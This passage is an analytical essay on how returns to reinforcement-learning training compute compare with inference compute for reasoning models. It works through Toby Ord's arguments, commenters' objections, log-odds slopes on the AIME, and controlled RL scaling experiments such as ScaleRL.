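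Not all of these tokens are the kind of thinking shown in the o1 chart. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to a model to 16,000 reasoning tokens. A larger budget therefore allowed more rounds of work, with repeated submissions on all benchmarks and tools on some, rather than one longer train of thought. Their FrontierMath results, on research-level mathematics, come from only 12 problems. Matching budgets also doesn't remove the confounding, because Anthropic and OpenAI will have changed the base model, the data and the RL recipe between releases, along with the amount of RL. To isolate the effect of the amount of RL, researchers need copies of one model that differ only in how long the RL ran, which in practice means training the models themselves.

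## How ceilings and accuracy scores distort the slopes

Accuracy follows an S-curve as compute increases, so a slope in percentage points depends on both the method under study and where on the curve the researcher measures it. Two copies of one model that differed only in the length of their RL runs would therefore give different slopes on an easy exam and a hard one.

### One process, several slopes

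The effect is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. An accuracy of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, 50% means 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four:

| Compute | Odds | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 to 4 | 20% | |
| 10x | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 100x | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 points |
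| 1,000x | 16 to 1 | 94% | 14 points |
| 10,000x | 64 to 1 | 98% | 4 points |

The process is the same in every row, yet the gain shrinks from 30 points to 4. A researcher who measured the first two steps would report 30 points per tenfold increase, and one who measured the last two would report 9. If the first had been studying thinking and the second RL, they would wrongly conclude that thinking works three times as well as RL.

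One remedy is to compare the two methods over the same stretch of accuracy. The other is to use a scale on which a process like this one gives a straight line. That scale is the log-odds,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the accuracy. It equals 0 at 50%, −1.39 at 20% and +1.39 at 80%. Multiplying the odds by four adds 1.39 wherever the model starts.

### The o1 and o3 slopes in log-odds

Ord calculates in percentage points, but his readings can be converted to log-odds. o1's thinking line rises from −1.39 (20%) to +1.39 (80%) over two orders of magnitude, or 1.39 per tenfold increase. Its RL line rises from −0.71 (33%) to +0.66 (66%), also over two orders of magnitude, or 0.69 per tenfold increase. The line in the longer chart from the o3 launch rises from −1.05 (26%) to +1.99 (88%) over four orders of magnitude, or 0.76 per tenfold increase.

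| Row of dots | Log-odds per tenfold increase | Effect on the odds | Compute to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 1.39 | times 4.0 | 100x |
| o1, RL training | 0.69 | times 2.0 | about 11,000x |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 0.76 | times 2.1 | about 4,500x |

Ten times the inference compute quadruples o1's odds of solving a problem, while ten times the RL compute roughly doubles them. In log-odds, the inference slope is 2.0 times the first RL slope and 1.8 times the second. In percentage points, those ratios were 1.8 and 1.9.

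For the o1 pair, the change of scale makes RL look worse compared with thinking. The training dots all lie between 33% and 66%, where an S-curve is steepest, while the thinking dots reach into the flatter stretches at both ends. In the o3 chart, the change favors RL because the last dots are near the top, where each percentage point is harder to gain. The upper limit on accuracy doesn't explain why the o1 RL line is shallower, because the gap remains when both lines are compared over the same range. Going from 33% to 66% takes about 10 times the compute on the thinking line, and it took 100 times on the RL line.

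The exchange rate is still imprecise, though. Going from 20% to 80% takes almost 10,000 times the RL compute if the last o3 data point is really at 85%, and about 2,000 times if it is at 91%.

Using log-odds also assumes that both curves approach 100%. If o1's RL run, with whatever amount of thinking OpenAI allowed it, would have levelled off at 80%, its slope measured against that ceiling is 0.95 and the ratio falls to about 1.5. That lower ratio would hardly favour RL, because the run could then never get from 20% to 80%, however much compute it used. If the thinking curve levels off at 90% and the RL curve at 100%, the ratio rises to 2.4. Data points from the middle of a curve barely help distinguish these cases.

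### Fifteen problems are a small sample

A benchmark score is an estimate of a model's true accuracy, p. If the model attempts each of n problems once, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, that is 13 points for one AIME paper of 15 problems and 9 points for both of a year's papers, which have 30 problems in total. The usual 95% margin is about twice as wide, so a single run through 30 problems can barely separate a model at 45% from one at 60%.

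The formula combines random variation in the model's answers with random variation in which problems are on the exam, and repeated attempts reduce only the first. On an invented exam of 30 problems, a model might solve ten problems 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10% of the time. Its expected score is 50%. The standard error is about 7 points for a single run and less than 1 point for an average over 64 runs. But across exams with different problems and the same general mix of difficulty, the model's score would still vary by about 6 points, however many runs were averaged.

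Luck in the model's attempts affects a slope more than luck in the choice of problems, because an easy set of problems raises every score on the chart. With one run at each compute level, a slope calculated from the two ends of a 100x range would have a standard error of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute on 30 problems, and 7 on 15. That is enough to cast some doubt on the difference between the slopes of 30 and 16.5.

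OpenAI does not give the number of runs behind each dot. It must have averaged several for o1's headline score of 74%, because a single run through 15 or 30 problems cannot produce a score between 73% and 77%. The dots in both panels also lie closer to a straight line than they would if each were off by 7 points. Sampling noise is probably a minor weakness of the o1 charts. The small number of problems is a bigger weakness, because an exam with fewer problems of medium difficulty would have given a flatter line for the same model.

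### Averages and votes

Averaging the scores of 64 runs gives a more precise estimate of pass@1, while scoring only the most common answer among the 64 gives a different and usually higher score. Switching between these methods can change the shape of a curve.

Suppose that in the invented exam, the right answer is the most common one for the first 20 problems, and some wrong answer is more common for the last ten. Voting then raises the score from 50% to about 67%. If further RL raises the success rate on the middle ten problems from 50% to 80%, pass@1 rises by 10 points, but the voting score doesn't change because voting had already solved those problems. A plot of voting scores would show no gain from RL until the right answer overtook the most common wrong one on one of the last ten problems.

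Voting also gives a shallower inference slope than longer thinking does. o1 went from 74% to 83% with 64 times as many attempts, which is 0.30 log-odds per tenfold increase. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, or 0.51 per tenfold increase. Both slopes are below the 1.39 for longer thinking and the 0.69 for RL. This gives little support to Epoch AI's suggestion that such methods would make the returns to inference look even better. They raise the score above what one attempt achieves, but they would extend the curve for longer thinking at a gentler slope. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since OpenAI applied it to a model that was already thinking at length.

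A straight line does not show which method produced it, either. Ord's guide for Forethought cites experiments in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Those results also look nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord guessed that o1 does better than such brute force, but he could not show it from the chart.

### When a benchmark runs out

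OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME because it found that leading models did too well on two older sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, for those scores to tell the models apart. The AIME soon became too easy as well. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three researchers whose model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one speaker recalls that the measure of progress moved from the AIME to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and calls the pace astonishing.

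When a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum, every slope looks small. Going from 90% to 98% is only 8 points, but in log-odds it is about as large as going from 50% to 85%. The log-odds scale shows the full size of the gain but also enlarges the noise. For one run through 30 problems, the standard error at 98% is about 1.3 log-odds, nearly as large as the gain from ten times as much thinking. A single mistake in the answer key would also limit a perfect model to 97%.

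Nobody can usefully repeat OpenAI's AIME comparison with the models of late 2026. A new comparison would need a harder exam, and its slopes would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

### Does RL raise the level at which thinking stops helping?

When Ord published his essay in October 2025, one commenter objected online that he had measured the wrong part of the curve. As a model thinks longer, its score rises and eventually levels off. The commenter argued that more RL raises the score at which this happens, and that RL makes sense only for reaching scores that the existing model could not reach by thinking longer.

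An invented example shows how much a slope from the middle of the curve can miss:

| Thinking | Accuracy with less RL | Accuracy with more RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| 10x | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| 100x | 36% | 58% | 22 points |
| 1,000x | 40% | 74% | 34 points |
| 10,000x | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

In the top row, a little more thinking would make up for the missing RL. In the bottom row, no amount would.

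The commenter applied the point to Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, which the commenter guessed had at least 10,000 times as much RL as its purely pre-trained version. If 10,000 times as much RL improves performance as much as 100 times as much thinking, xAI could have skipped the RL and matched Grok 4's performance by letting the pre-trained model run for 100 times as long. Hardly anyone believes that, and Ord did not defend it in his reply.

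He answered much as he had in his analysis of the Sonnet pair. He argued that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer reasoning productive, and that someone has to pay for that reasoning each time the model is used. RL therefore does not avoid a tenfold or hundredfold rise in the cost of a query.

In the Forethought guide, Ord gave the example of a new method that levels off at 80% where earlier ones levelled off at 40%, and called that a substantial improvement. The slope comparison in his essay months later does not account for higher ceilings.

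The two ended up closer than they began but still disagreed about what comes next. The commenter found it reasonable, and not very contrarian, to claim that more RL unlocks harder tasks but requires longer reasoning. But the essay's closing line, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, had sounded to the commenter like a forecast of stagnation. Ord conceded that the line came across more strongly than he had intended, and in his preprint the following month he wrote "may be losing" instead. The commenter expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much as the last three, because they would unlock still more thinking. Ord expected progress to slow as costs rose.

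The objection seriously weakens Ord's Claude Sonnet comparison, because he measured the effect of RL there at short lengths, near the top row of the table. The o1 training panel may be less affected. If OpenAI let every checkpoint think without a length limit, each dot already includes some of the benefit of a higher ceiling, and the RL slope is still half the thinking slope. But the thinking panel shows only the trained model, whose accuracy is still rising at 80%. Testing whether RL raised the ceiling would require the same panel for an early checkpoint.

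Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as inference scaling. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* reserves the term for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Under this definition, using ten times the tokens to finish a job ten times as large doesn't count. If a new model does better at the same low fraction of human cost, that gain did not come from inference scaling either, contrary to Ord. The distinction makes no difference on the AIME, where every problem stays the same size, but it matters a lot for software projects.

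### Where thinking curves level off

The ceiling argument holds only if thinking curves really flatten, and at different heights for different models. The clearest examples come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike accuracy, the time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a flat stretch is less likely to be an artefact of the scale.

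*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines METR's curves of time horizon against token cost. The line for human engineers keeps rising, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, but the curves for AI models all flatten. Ord marks a model's saturation point where its curve is a tenth as steep as at the model's most cost-effective point, so that 10% more spending raises the time horizon by only 1%. At that rate, spending ten times as much would raise it by about 26%.

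The models, which range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, level off at time horizons that differ by a factor of about 15. This supports the commenter, because extra spending on the weaker models would not have closed that gap. But the base models also differ, so we can't tell from this how much of the gap is due to RL.

The curves cross on a similar METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars. Ord notes that o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets, although the later models presumably had more RL. Comparing the models only at those budgets would make extra RL look harmful.

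Some of the flat stretches may be misleading. A few curves jump at the end because the model submitted its answer only then, so it was probably still making progress while its score was flat. METR may also have stopped GPT-5 before its score levelled off.

ARC-AGI puzzles give a rougher example. On the chart that Ord discusses in the Forethought guide, a version of o3 rose from 76% at a low-compute setting to 88% at one using very roughly 100 times as much. If the odds of a correct answer had kept quadrupling with every tenfold increase in compute, o3 would have reached 98%, so the 100% ceiling alone doesn't explain the flattening. The guide also suggests that o1 may have levelled off at a lower score on the same puzzles, but the chart has no results for the two models at equal cost, and OpenAI had tuned this version of o3 for the benchmark.

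Another limit may come from the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, it is a million tokens. A model that reasons for longer than that has to replace its earlier working with a summary, which loses detail. In a 2026 comment, Ord observed that the usual scaling curves stop before this point and guessed that they would continue past it at a slightly lower slope. Splitting the work among ten agents with 900,000 tokens each would not obviously help, because the agents would have to read summaries of one another's work.

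He had no data for the kink. The nearest evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's study, in which newer models gained from budgets of millions of tokens even though each call had a tight limit on reasoning. A model can therefore make progress well beyond what fits into one train of thought.

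## Theoretical reasons why RL might scale worse

OpenAI's charts show a shallower line for RL than for inference on one exam, but they don't show why. Ord's rule would be easier to believe if something about RL itself caused the difference. Ord has proposed one possible cause, that a model can learn very little from RL per unit of compute.

### One bit per attempt

He set out the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a September 2025 essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published. The essay measures in bits how much a model can learn. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

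In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens to choose from, so each correction can carry at most about 16 bits of information. Most tokens become fairly predictable once the model knows the language and has read the preceding text, and Ord estimates that the average correction carries about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters, roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, by the roughly 10¹³ tokens it was trained on, and again gets 3 bits per token.

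In RL with checkable rewards, the model writes a whole attempt and is then marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, also says that the number of bits per attempt is fixed, however many tokens the attempt takes. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and its May 2025 update used about 23,000, so Ord assumes less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For METR's long software tasks, he guesses about a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that RL reduces the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The low end of that range is for attempts of a few hundred tokens.

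The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's RL run could each supply at most one bit about whether the answer was right, or 5.3 million bits in total. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies 44 trillion bits, about 8 million times as many. Yet the RL run raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 62 percentage points.

Ord cautions that these counts are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. Bits also differ in value, and those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, for example, are of little use.

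### Why so few bits can do so much

The last of these caveats matters most. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, notes that RL often brings strong gains within as few as ten training steps. It argues that most of what a model learns in pre-training is noise for any given task, while the single bit from RL bears directly on whether the model solves it. The post also claims that training a model on its own successful attempts, with a correction at every token, works less well than RL, although counting bits would predict the opposite. The researcher describes the post as speculative and gives no figures.

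*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) provides better evidence. They used RL to train only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in an 8-billion-parameter language model, which then scored 91% on GSM8K. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. GSM8K is now an easy test, but on harder ones, including the AIME, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. RL doesn't need trillions of bits of feedback to learn an improvement that fits into so few bytes.

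Researchers can also supply more feedback and measure how much it helps. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own attempts, as in RL, but a stronger model grades every token. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that this brought a model to 70% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. The feedback came thousands of times as often, but the saving was only a factor of 10, and between 9 and 30 across the company's tests. Even this comparison favors dense feedback, because it leaves out the compute needed to train the stronger model.

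Ord argues that RL succeeds despite the shortage of bits because the shortage reduces breadth. A model trained with RL becomes very good at the tasks its developers chose, whereas pre-training also improves it at thousands of tasks that nobody had in mind. His example is a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. If he is right, the shortage should have little effect on mathematics exams, because developers train models for mathematics. It is therefore a weak explanation for a shallow slope on the AIME.

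### A constant handicap doesn't flatten the line

Ord's essay on the o1 charts nonetheless connected the two, and Ord's preprint still says that the poor scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency" of RL. A commenter whom Ord addressed as Jacob pointed out online that this runs together two things that Ord himself separates in his guide to logarithmic charts, shifting a line and changing its slope. Suppose a method follows the log-linear formula and a second method works the same way but needs F times as much compute for every result. The second method's line is

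accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute / F) = (a − b × log₁₀ F) + b × log₁₀(compute).

The starting level falls, but the slope b stays the same. With F = 10,000, the whole line moves four orders of magnitude to the right. The 10,000 in Ord's exchange rate between RL and thinking is instead the factor by which RL compute has to *grow*, and a constant factor like F doesn't change it.

Ord replied that he had meant a qualitative connection, and agreed that the explanation was not quite the right shape for the observation.

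*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that shows a handicap of this kind. The researchers trained small networks with RL to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They then made it harder to tell which action had earned a reward by also crediting each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon of up to 256 steps. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the horizon. On a plot of the best network size against training compute, a longer horizon mainly moved the line sideways.

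Hilton and colleagues found that the line for the simplest digit task had nearly the same slope as the line for the video game Dota 2, but a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on the game. The networks were trained from scratch, and Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact slopes. They also speculate that the effective horizon may lengthen during training as a system moves on to skills with slower feedback. In that case, the handicap would grow throughout the run and the line would become flatter.

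### Which handicaps grow during training

Jacob suggested three reasons why RL might lose efficiency faster than the alternatives as training goes on: rewards become more predictable, the model overfits to its training problems, and attempts become longer.

A verdict carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, each verdict carries on average

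−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

DeepSeek's method also gets nothing from problems on which all 16 attempts agree. The project page for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a method that provides feedback on each token, gives this as one of the weaknesses of such training. If every problem had the same success rate, the losses would be:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Problems on which all 16 attempts agree |
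|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | almost none |
| 80% | 0.72 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 85% |

The loss of information is modest up to a 90% success rate but severe at 99%, which Ord notes is a problem for anyone who wants very reliable models. But the same effect occurs in pre-training, where 16 bits per token fall to about 3, so it is unclear whether this counts against RL in particular.

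In the table, a success rate of 1% gives the same 0.08 bits as 99%, so when success is rare, RL becomes more efficient as the success rate rises. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, emphasizes this in an essay that splits bits per unit of compute into attempts per unit of compute and bits per attempt. If a task's answer is one token out of 100,000, a model that guesses at random learns about 17 bits from being shown the right answer, but only about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right. Patel argues that RL can compete with pre-training only over a narrow stretch at the end of training, once the model is already fairly good. This explains why RL needs a strong base model, but not why the slope would be shallow afterwards, because the handicap Patel describes shrinks as the model improves.

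Developers can also keep success rates near 50% by moving to harder problems as the model improves. Patel suggests that self-play had the same effect for game-playing systems, since the opponent was always about as strong. But for reasoning models, harder problems usually take longer attempts, which use more compute.

Overfitting occurs when a model gets better at its training problems without getting better at the test problems. As this happens, each reward provides less and less information that is useful on other problems. DeepSeek's run had not gone far toward overfitting. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 1.6 passes through the training set, which we calculate contained about 208,000 problems. With 100 times as many steps and no new problems, the model would have seen each one 160 times.

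Jacob thought overfitting did make RL scale worse in 2025, but expected it to matter less later. RL compute started so low that companies could multiply it more cheaply than they could collect good problems. Once compute becomes expensive, better data will be a better investment, and the slope of performance against RL compute should recover somewhat.

### How longer attempts can halve the slope

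Longer attempts are the best candidate, because their effect is easy to calculate and DeepSeek has published the length of its model's attempts.

Suppose accuracy rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training steps, and the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the step number. The compute for each step then grows in the same proportion, so the total for S steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + S, or about S²/2. This means 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Accuracy therefore rises by b points instead of the 2b it would gain at constant length, which halves the slope of accuracy against log compute.

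If length grows as the step number to the power k, total compute grows as S to the power k + 1, and

accuracy = a + (b / (k + 1)) × log₁₀(compute).

| Growth in length | Steps bought by 100x the compute | Slope compared with constant length |
|---|---|---|
| none (k = 0) | 100x | 1 |
| square root of the step number (k = ½) | 22x | ⅔ |
| in proportion to the step number (k = 1) | 10x | ½ |
| square of the step number (k = 2) | 4.6x | ⅓ |

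In the discussion, Ord proposed the case k = 1 after looking at the length chart in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Jacob supplied the general rule. Ord read the chart as a steady rise from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 "episodes", or about one token per episode. The axis counts training steps of 512 attempts each, not episodes. The difference doesn't affect the derivation, which depends only on how length grows from step to step.

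The starting length matters, though. If attempts grow by one token per step, an attempt at step 500 is about 1,000 tokens long, half of which were there at the start. Compute therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of steps early in the run, and the squared term dominates only after about the first thousand steps. On Ord's reading of the chart, a 100x increase in compute took the model from about step 500 to step 8,000. That is 16 times as many steps, so the slope would be about 60% of its value with constant-length attempts.

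*Not all tokens are needed* (2026), a paper on more efficient RL training, also notes that attempts often lengthen as RL draws out deeper reasoning, which increases the memory and compute needed for each update. It cites a typical case in which generating the attempts takes about 70% of the training time. Its remedy is based on the claim that training need not use every token of an attempt.

The derivation assumes that accuracy depends only on the number of steps. Longer attempts use more compute, but they also help the model solve problems. By step 8,000, DeepSeek's attempts were about 18 times as long as at the start. At the slope of o1's thinking line, that increase alone would add 38 points, more than half of what the whole run gained. o1's slope may not apply to DeepSeek's model, but accuracy did jump when DeepSeek raised the length limit late in the run. Jacob suggested that developers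 could steepen the training slope by controlling length. That would certainly reduce the compute used per step, but it might also remove much of the accuracy gained from each step.

So we would expect a slope of half if o1's attempts lengthened in proportion to its training steps and if RL at constant length would have matched the slope for thinking. OpenAI has published nothing on the first condition, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the second. The derivation makes a shallow RL slope unsurprising but doesn't determine how shallow it should be. It also suggests that the slope depends partly on the RL recipe, since developers choose the length limits and the difficulty of the problems.

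### The factor of 1,000,000

Ord also compares RL with pre-training. He estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. A similar boost from RL would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute, an increase he considers out of reach for the foreseeable future. He reasons that 100 times the pre-training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute, and that each tenfold increase in inference compute matches a 100-fold increase in RL compute. A 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is three tenfold increases, so matching it takes 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, times the RL compute.

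The second link comes from the o1 and o3 charts, which Epoch AI considers thin evidence. It also extrapolates beyond them, since at o1's slope, 1,000 times as much thinking would add 90 points, nearly the exam's full range.

Ord relies on two sources for the first link. One is Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which each of two players tries to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that search when testing them. On a 9 × 9 board, 10 times the training compute could replace about 15 times the test-time compute. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the test-time compute, well short of 1,000 times.

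Jones used not pre-training but AlphaZero, a form of RL in which a network learns entirely by playing against itself. In Hex, ten times the RL compute helped more than ten times the inference compute, the reverse of what Ord finds for o1. The two kinds of RL differ a great deal, because AlphaZero gets detailed feedback on every move from its own search and always has a well-matched opponent. Still, the result is odd evidence for an argument that RL scales badly.

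Ord's other source is a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who collected exchange rates for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives the largest amount of training compute that each technique can replace and the inference compute that this takes. As a rule of thumb, they expected an order of magnitude of one to cost somewhat more than an order of magnitude of the other. The rates vary widely, and so does the end result if one applies Ord's factor of two to them:

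| Basis for the exchange rate | Inference worth 100x the training | RL worth 100x the training |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 15x | 200x |
| Tree search in games | 100x | 10,000x |
| Jones, Hex | 225x | 50,000x |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 800x | 600,000x |
| Ord's figure | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 10,000x | 100,000,000x |

Most of these rates hold over only 1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute, so even the 100x in the headings is an extrapolation. The exception is the rate for many attempts with checking that takes little compute, which holds over three orders. The table has no rate for chain of thought, which is how reasoning models use their extra inference compute.

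Ord described the same two sources more loosely in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay for Forethought. He wrote that ten times the inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. That range allows 100x to 10,000x for the first link, and therefore 10,000x to 100,000,000x for RL. His 1,000,000x is the midpoint in orders of magnitude.

In newer work on language models, Ruiloba Portilla found a 14-fold difference in tokens between models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, which is close to Jones's 15. If the same difference held for another tenfold increase in training compute, the first link would be about 200x and the result about 40,000x. The comparison is loose, though, and the models with more training compute are probably larger and so use more compute per token, which would lower the rate further.

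Multiplying the links also assumes that they measure the same thing. One link comes from playing strength in a board game and a mixture of other tasks, and the other comes from a mathematics exam, but their product is meant to describe the general improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord himself says that RL improves breadth least, so perhaps no amount of RL on mathematics would reproduce that improvement.

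Jacob accepted that RL probably scales worse than pre-training, partly because of longer attempts, but guessed that it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute, rather than Ord's 3. He thought the gap might be smaller still if attempts stayed the same length. On his estimate, matching 100 times the pre-training compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute. He had no measurements for this, but OpenAI's o3 chart already covers an increase of that size, whereas Ord's figure implies a 1,000,000-fold increase, two orders of magnitude beyond the chart's range.

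## Controlled experiments on RL training compute

Researchers who train their own models know how much compute each run used and can change one setting at a time. Outsiders studying the o1 and o3 charts have neither this information nor this control. But long RL runs are expensive, so most controlled experiments use models far smaller than the ones that leading companies sell.

### An S-curve with known compute

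The largest study of this kind is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, 100,000 of them in a single run. In most runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 other problems. With 16,000 attempts, random variation in the model's answers typically shifts the score by less than half a point.

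They fitted an S-curve to the scores:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute in GPU-hours, R(C) is the accuracy at that compute, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the accuracy ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a larger B makes accuracy rise more steeply. 1 divided by the denominator is the share of the total gain the model has made at compute C.

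For ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.318 and (C_mid / C)^B is 0.11, so the model has made 1/1.11, or 90%, of its total gain. The same calculation gives 27% at 1,500 GPU-hours and 97% at 16,000.

On this curve, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about one order of magnitude of compute, while accuracy on OpenAI's o3 chart climbs across four orders of magnitude. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI changed its recipe, and perhaps its base model, between o1 and o3, whereas each of Khatri's curves follows one recipe, one model and one set of problems.

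To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of their 100,000-hour run and predicted the second half. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the prediction was accurate. It was fairly easy, because by the fitted values the model had made 93% of its gain by the halfway point and had less than 5% more to make by the end. But the power law that researchers usually fit to pre-training failed the same test, putting the ceiling at 100%.

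### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, and changed one element at a time.

The most striking improvement came from using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In these runs, some processors generate attempts while others update the network. Small rounding differences make the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the size of each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. The higher precision reduced this mismatch. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 attempts per update raised it from 0.610 to 0.645.

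Other choices mostly affected speed, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to normalise the scores, and which of the problems the model had mastered to stop repeating. A method called PipelineRL immediately sends each update to the processors generating attempts, which cuts idle time and gets the model to roughly the same ceiling sooner. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

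The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 partly reflects how weak the starting recipe was. When single elements were removed from the finished ScaleRL recipe, nearly every version reached the same ceiling within the margin of error, including the version without the precision fix. The fix still helped on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model. Scout reached a ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

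The group warns in its ICLR 2026 slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. When one company's training curve flattens, a change of recipe, batch size or model may still raise it, which matters for Ord's forecast.

### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

In most of these runs, the model could think for at most 12,288 tokens. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserted a sentence saying that time was up, and the model had to answer.

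None of the improvement in those runs can have come from thinking beyond the 12,288-token limit. Better settings alone raised the ceiling by 9 points under that limit, which is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that RL mainly produces longer thinking. But attempts could still have grown longer within the limit. On Ord's reading, attempts in DeepSeek's run grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, which would have fit. Attempts by Khatri's model probably had less room to grow, because the researchers had first trained it on worked solutions of up to 12,000 tokens.

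They also ran ScaleRL with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The fitted values give these shares of each run's own total gain:

| GPU-hours | Limit of 12,288 tokens | Limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 79% | 18% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 94% |
| Ceiling | 0.610 | 0.645 |

Longer thinking raised the model's performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much training compute to get halfway to that ceiling. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the run with longer thinking still looked worse than the run with shorter thinking.

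Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on competitive programming and tested it on 456 contest problems. The model's attempts grew longer during RL, and its accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their average length. Ord would expect this relationship, but it would also appear if training improved the model's methods and lengthened its attempts at the same time.

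Zhang and colleagues also compared training recipes. In one, they used RL to train the model to judge whether a program was correct before training it to write programs. With attempts of about 70,000 tokens, this model solved about 38% of the problems, while the one without the extra stage levelled off at about 33%. Users get those 5 points without paying for longer answers. The extra stage used more RL compute but also a different kind of training data, so the result does not show what more of the original training would have done.

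A second change made the line steeper. The standard reward treats any attempt longer than 90,000 tokens as a failure. Zhang and colleagues instead drew the limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000, so a correct program of 75,000 tokens earned the reward half the time. This favours shorter solutions without penalising long attempts at problems the model has not yet solved.

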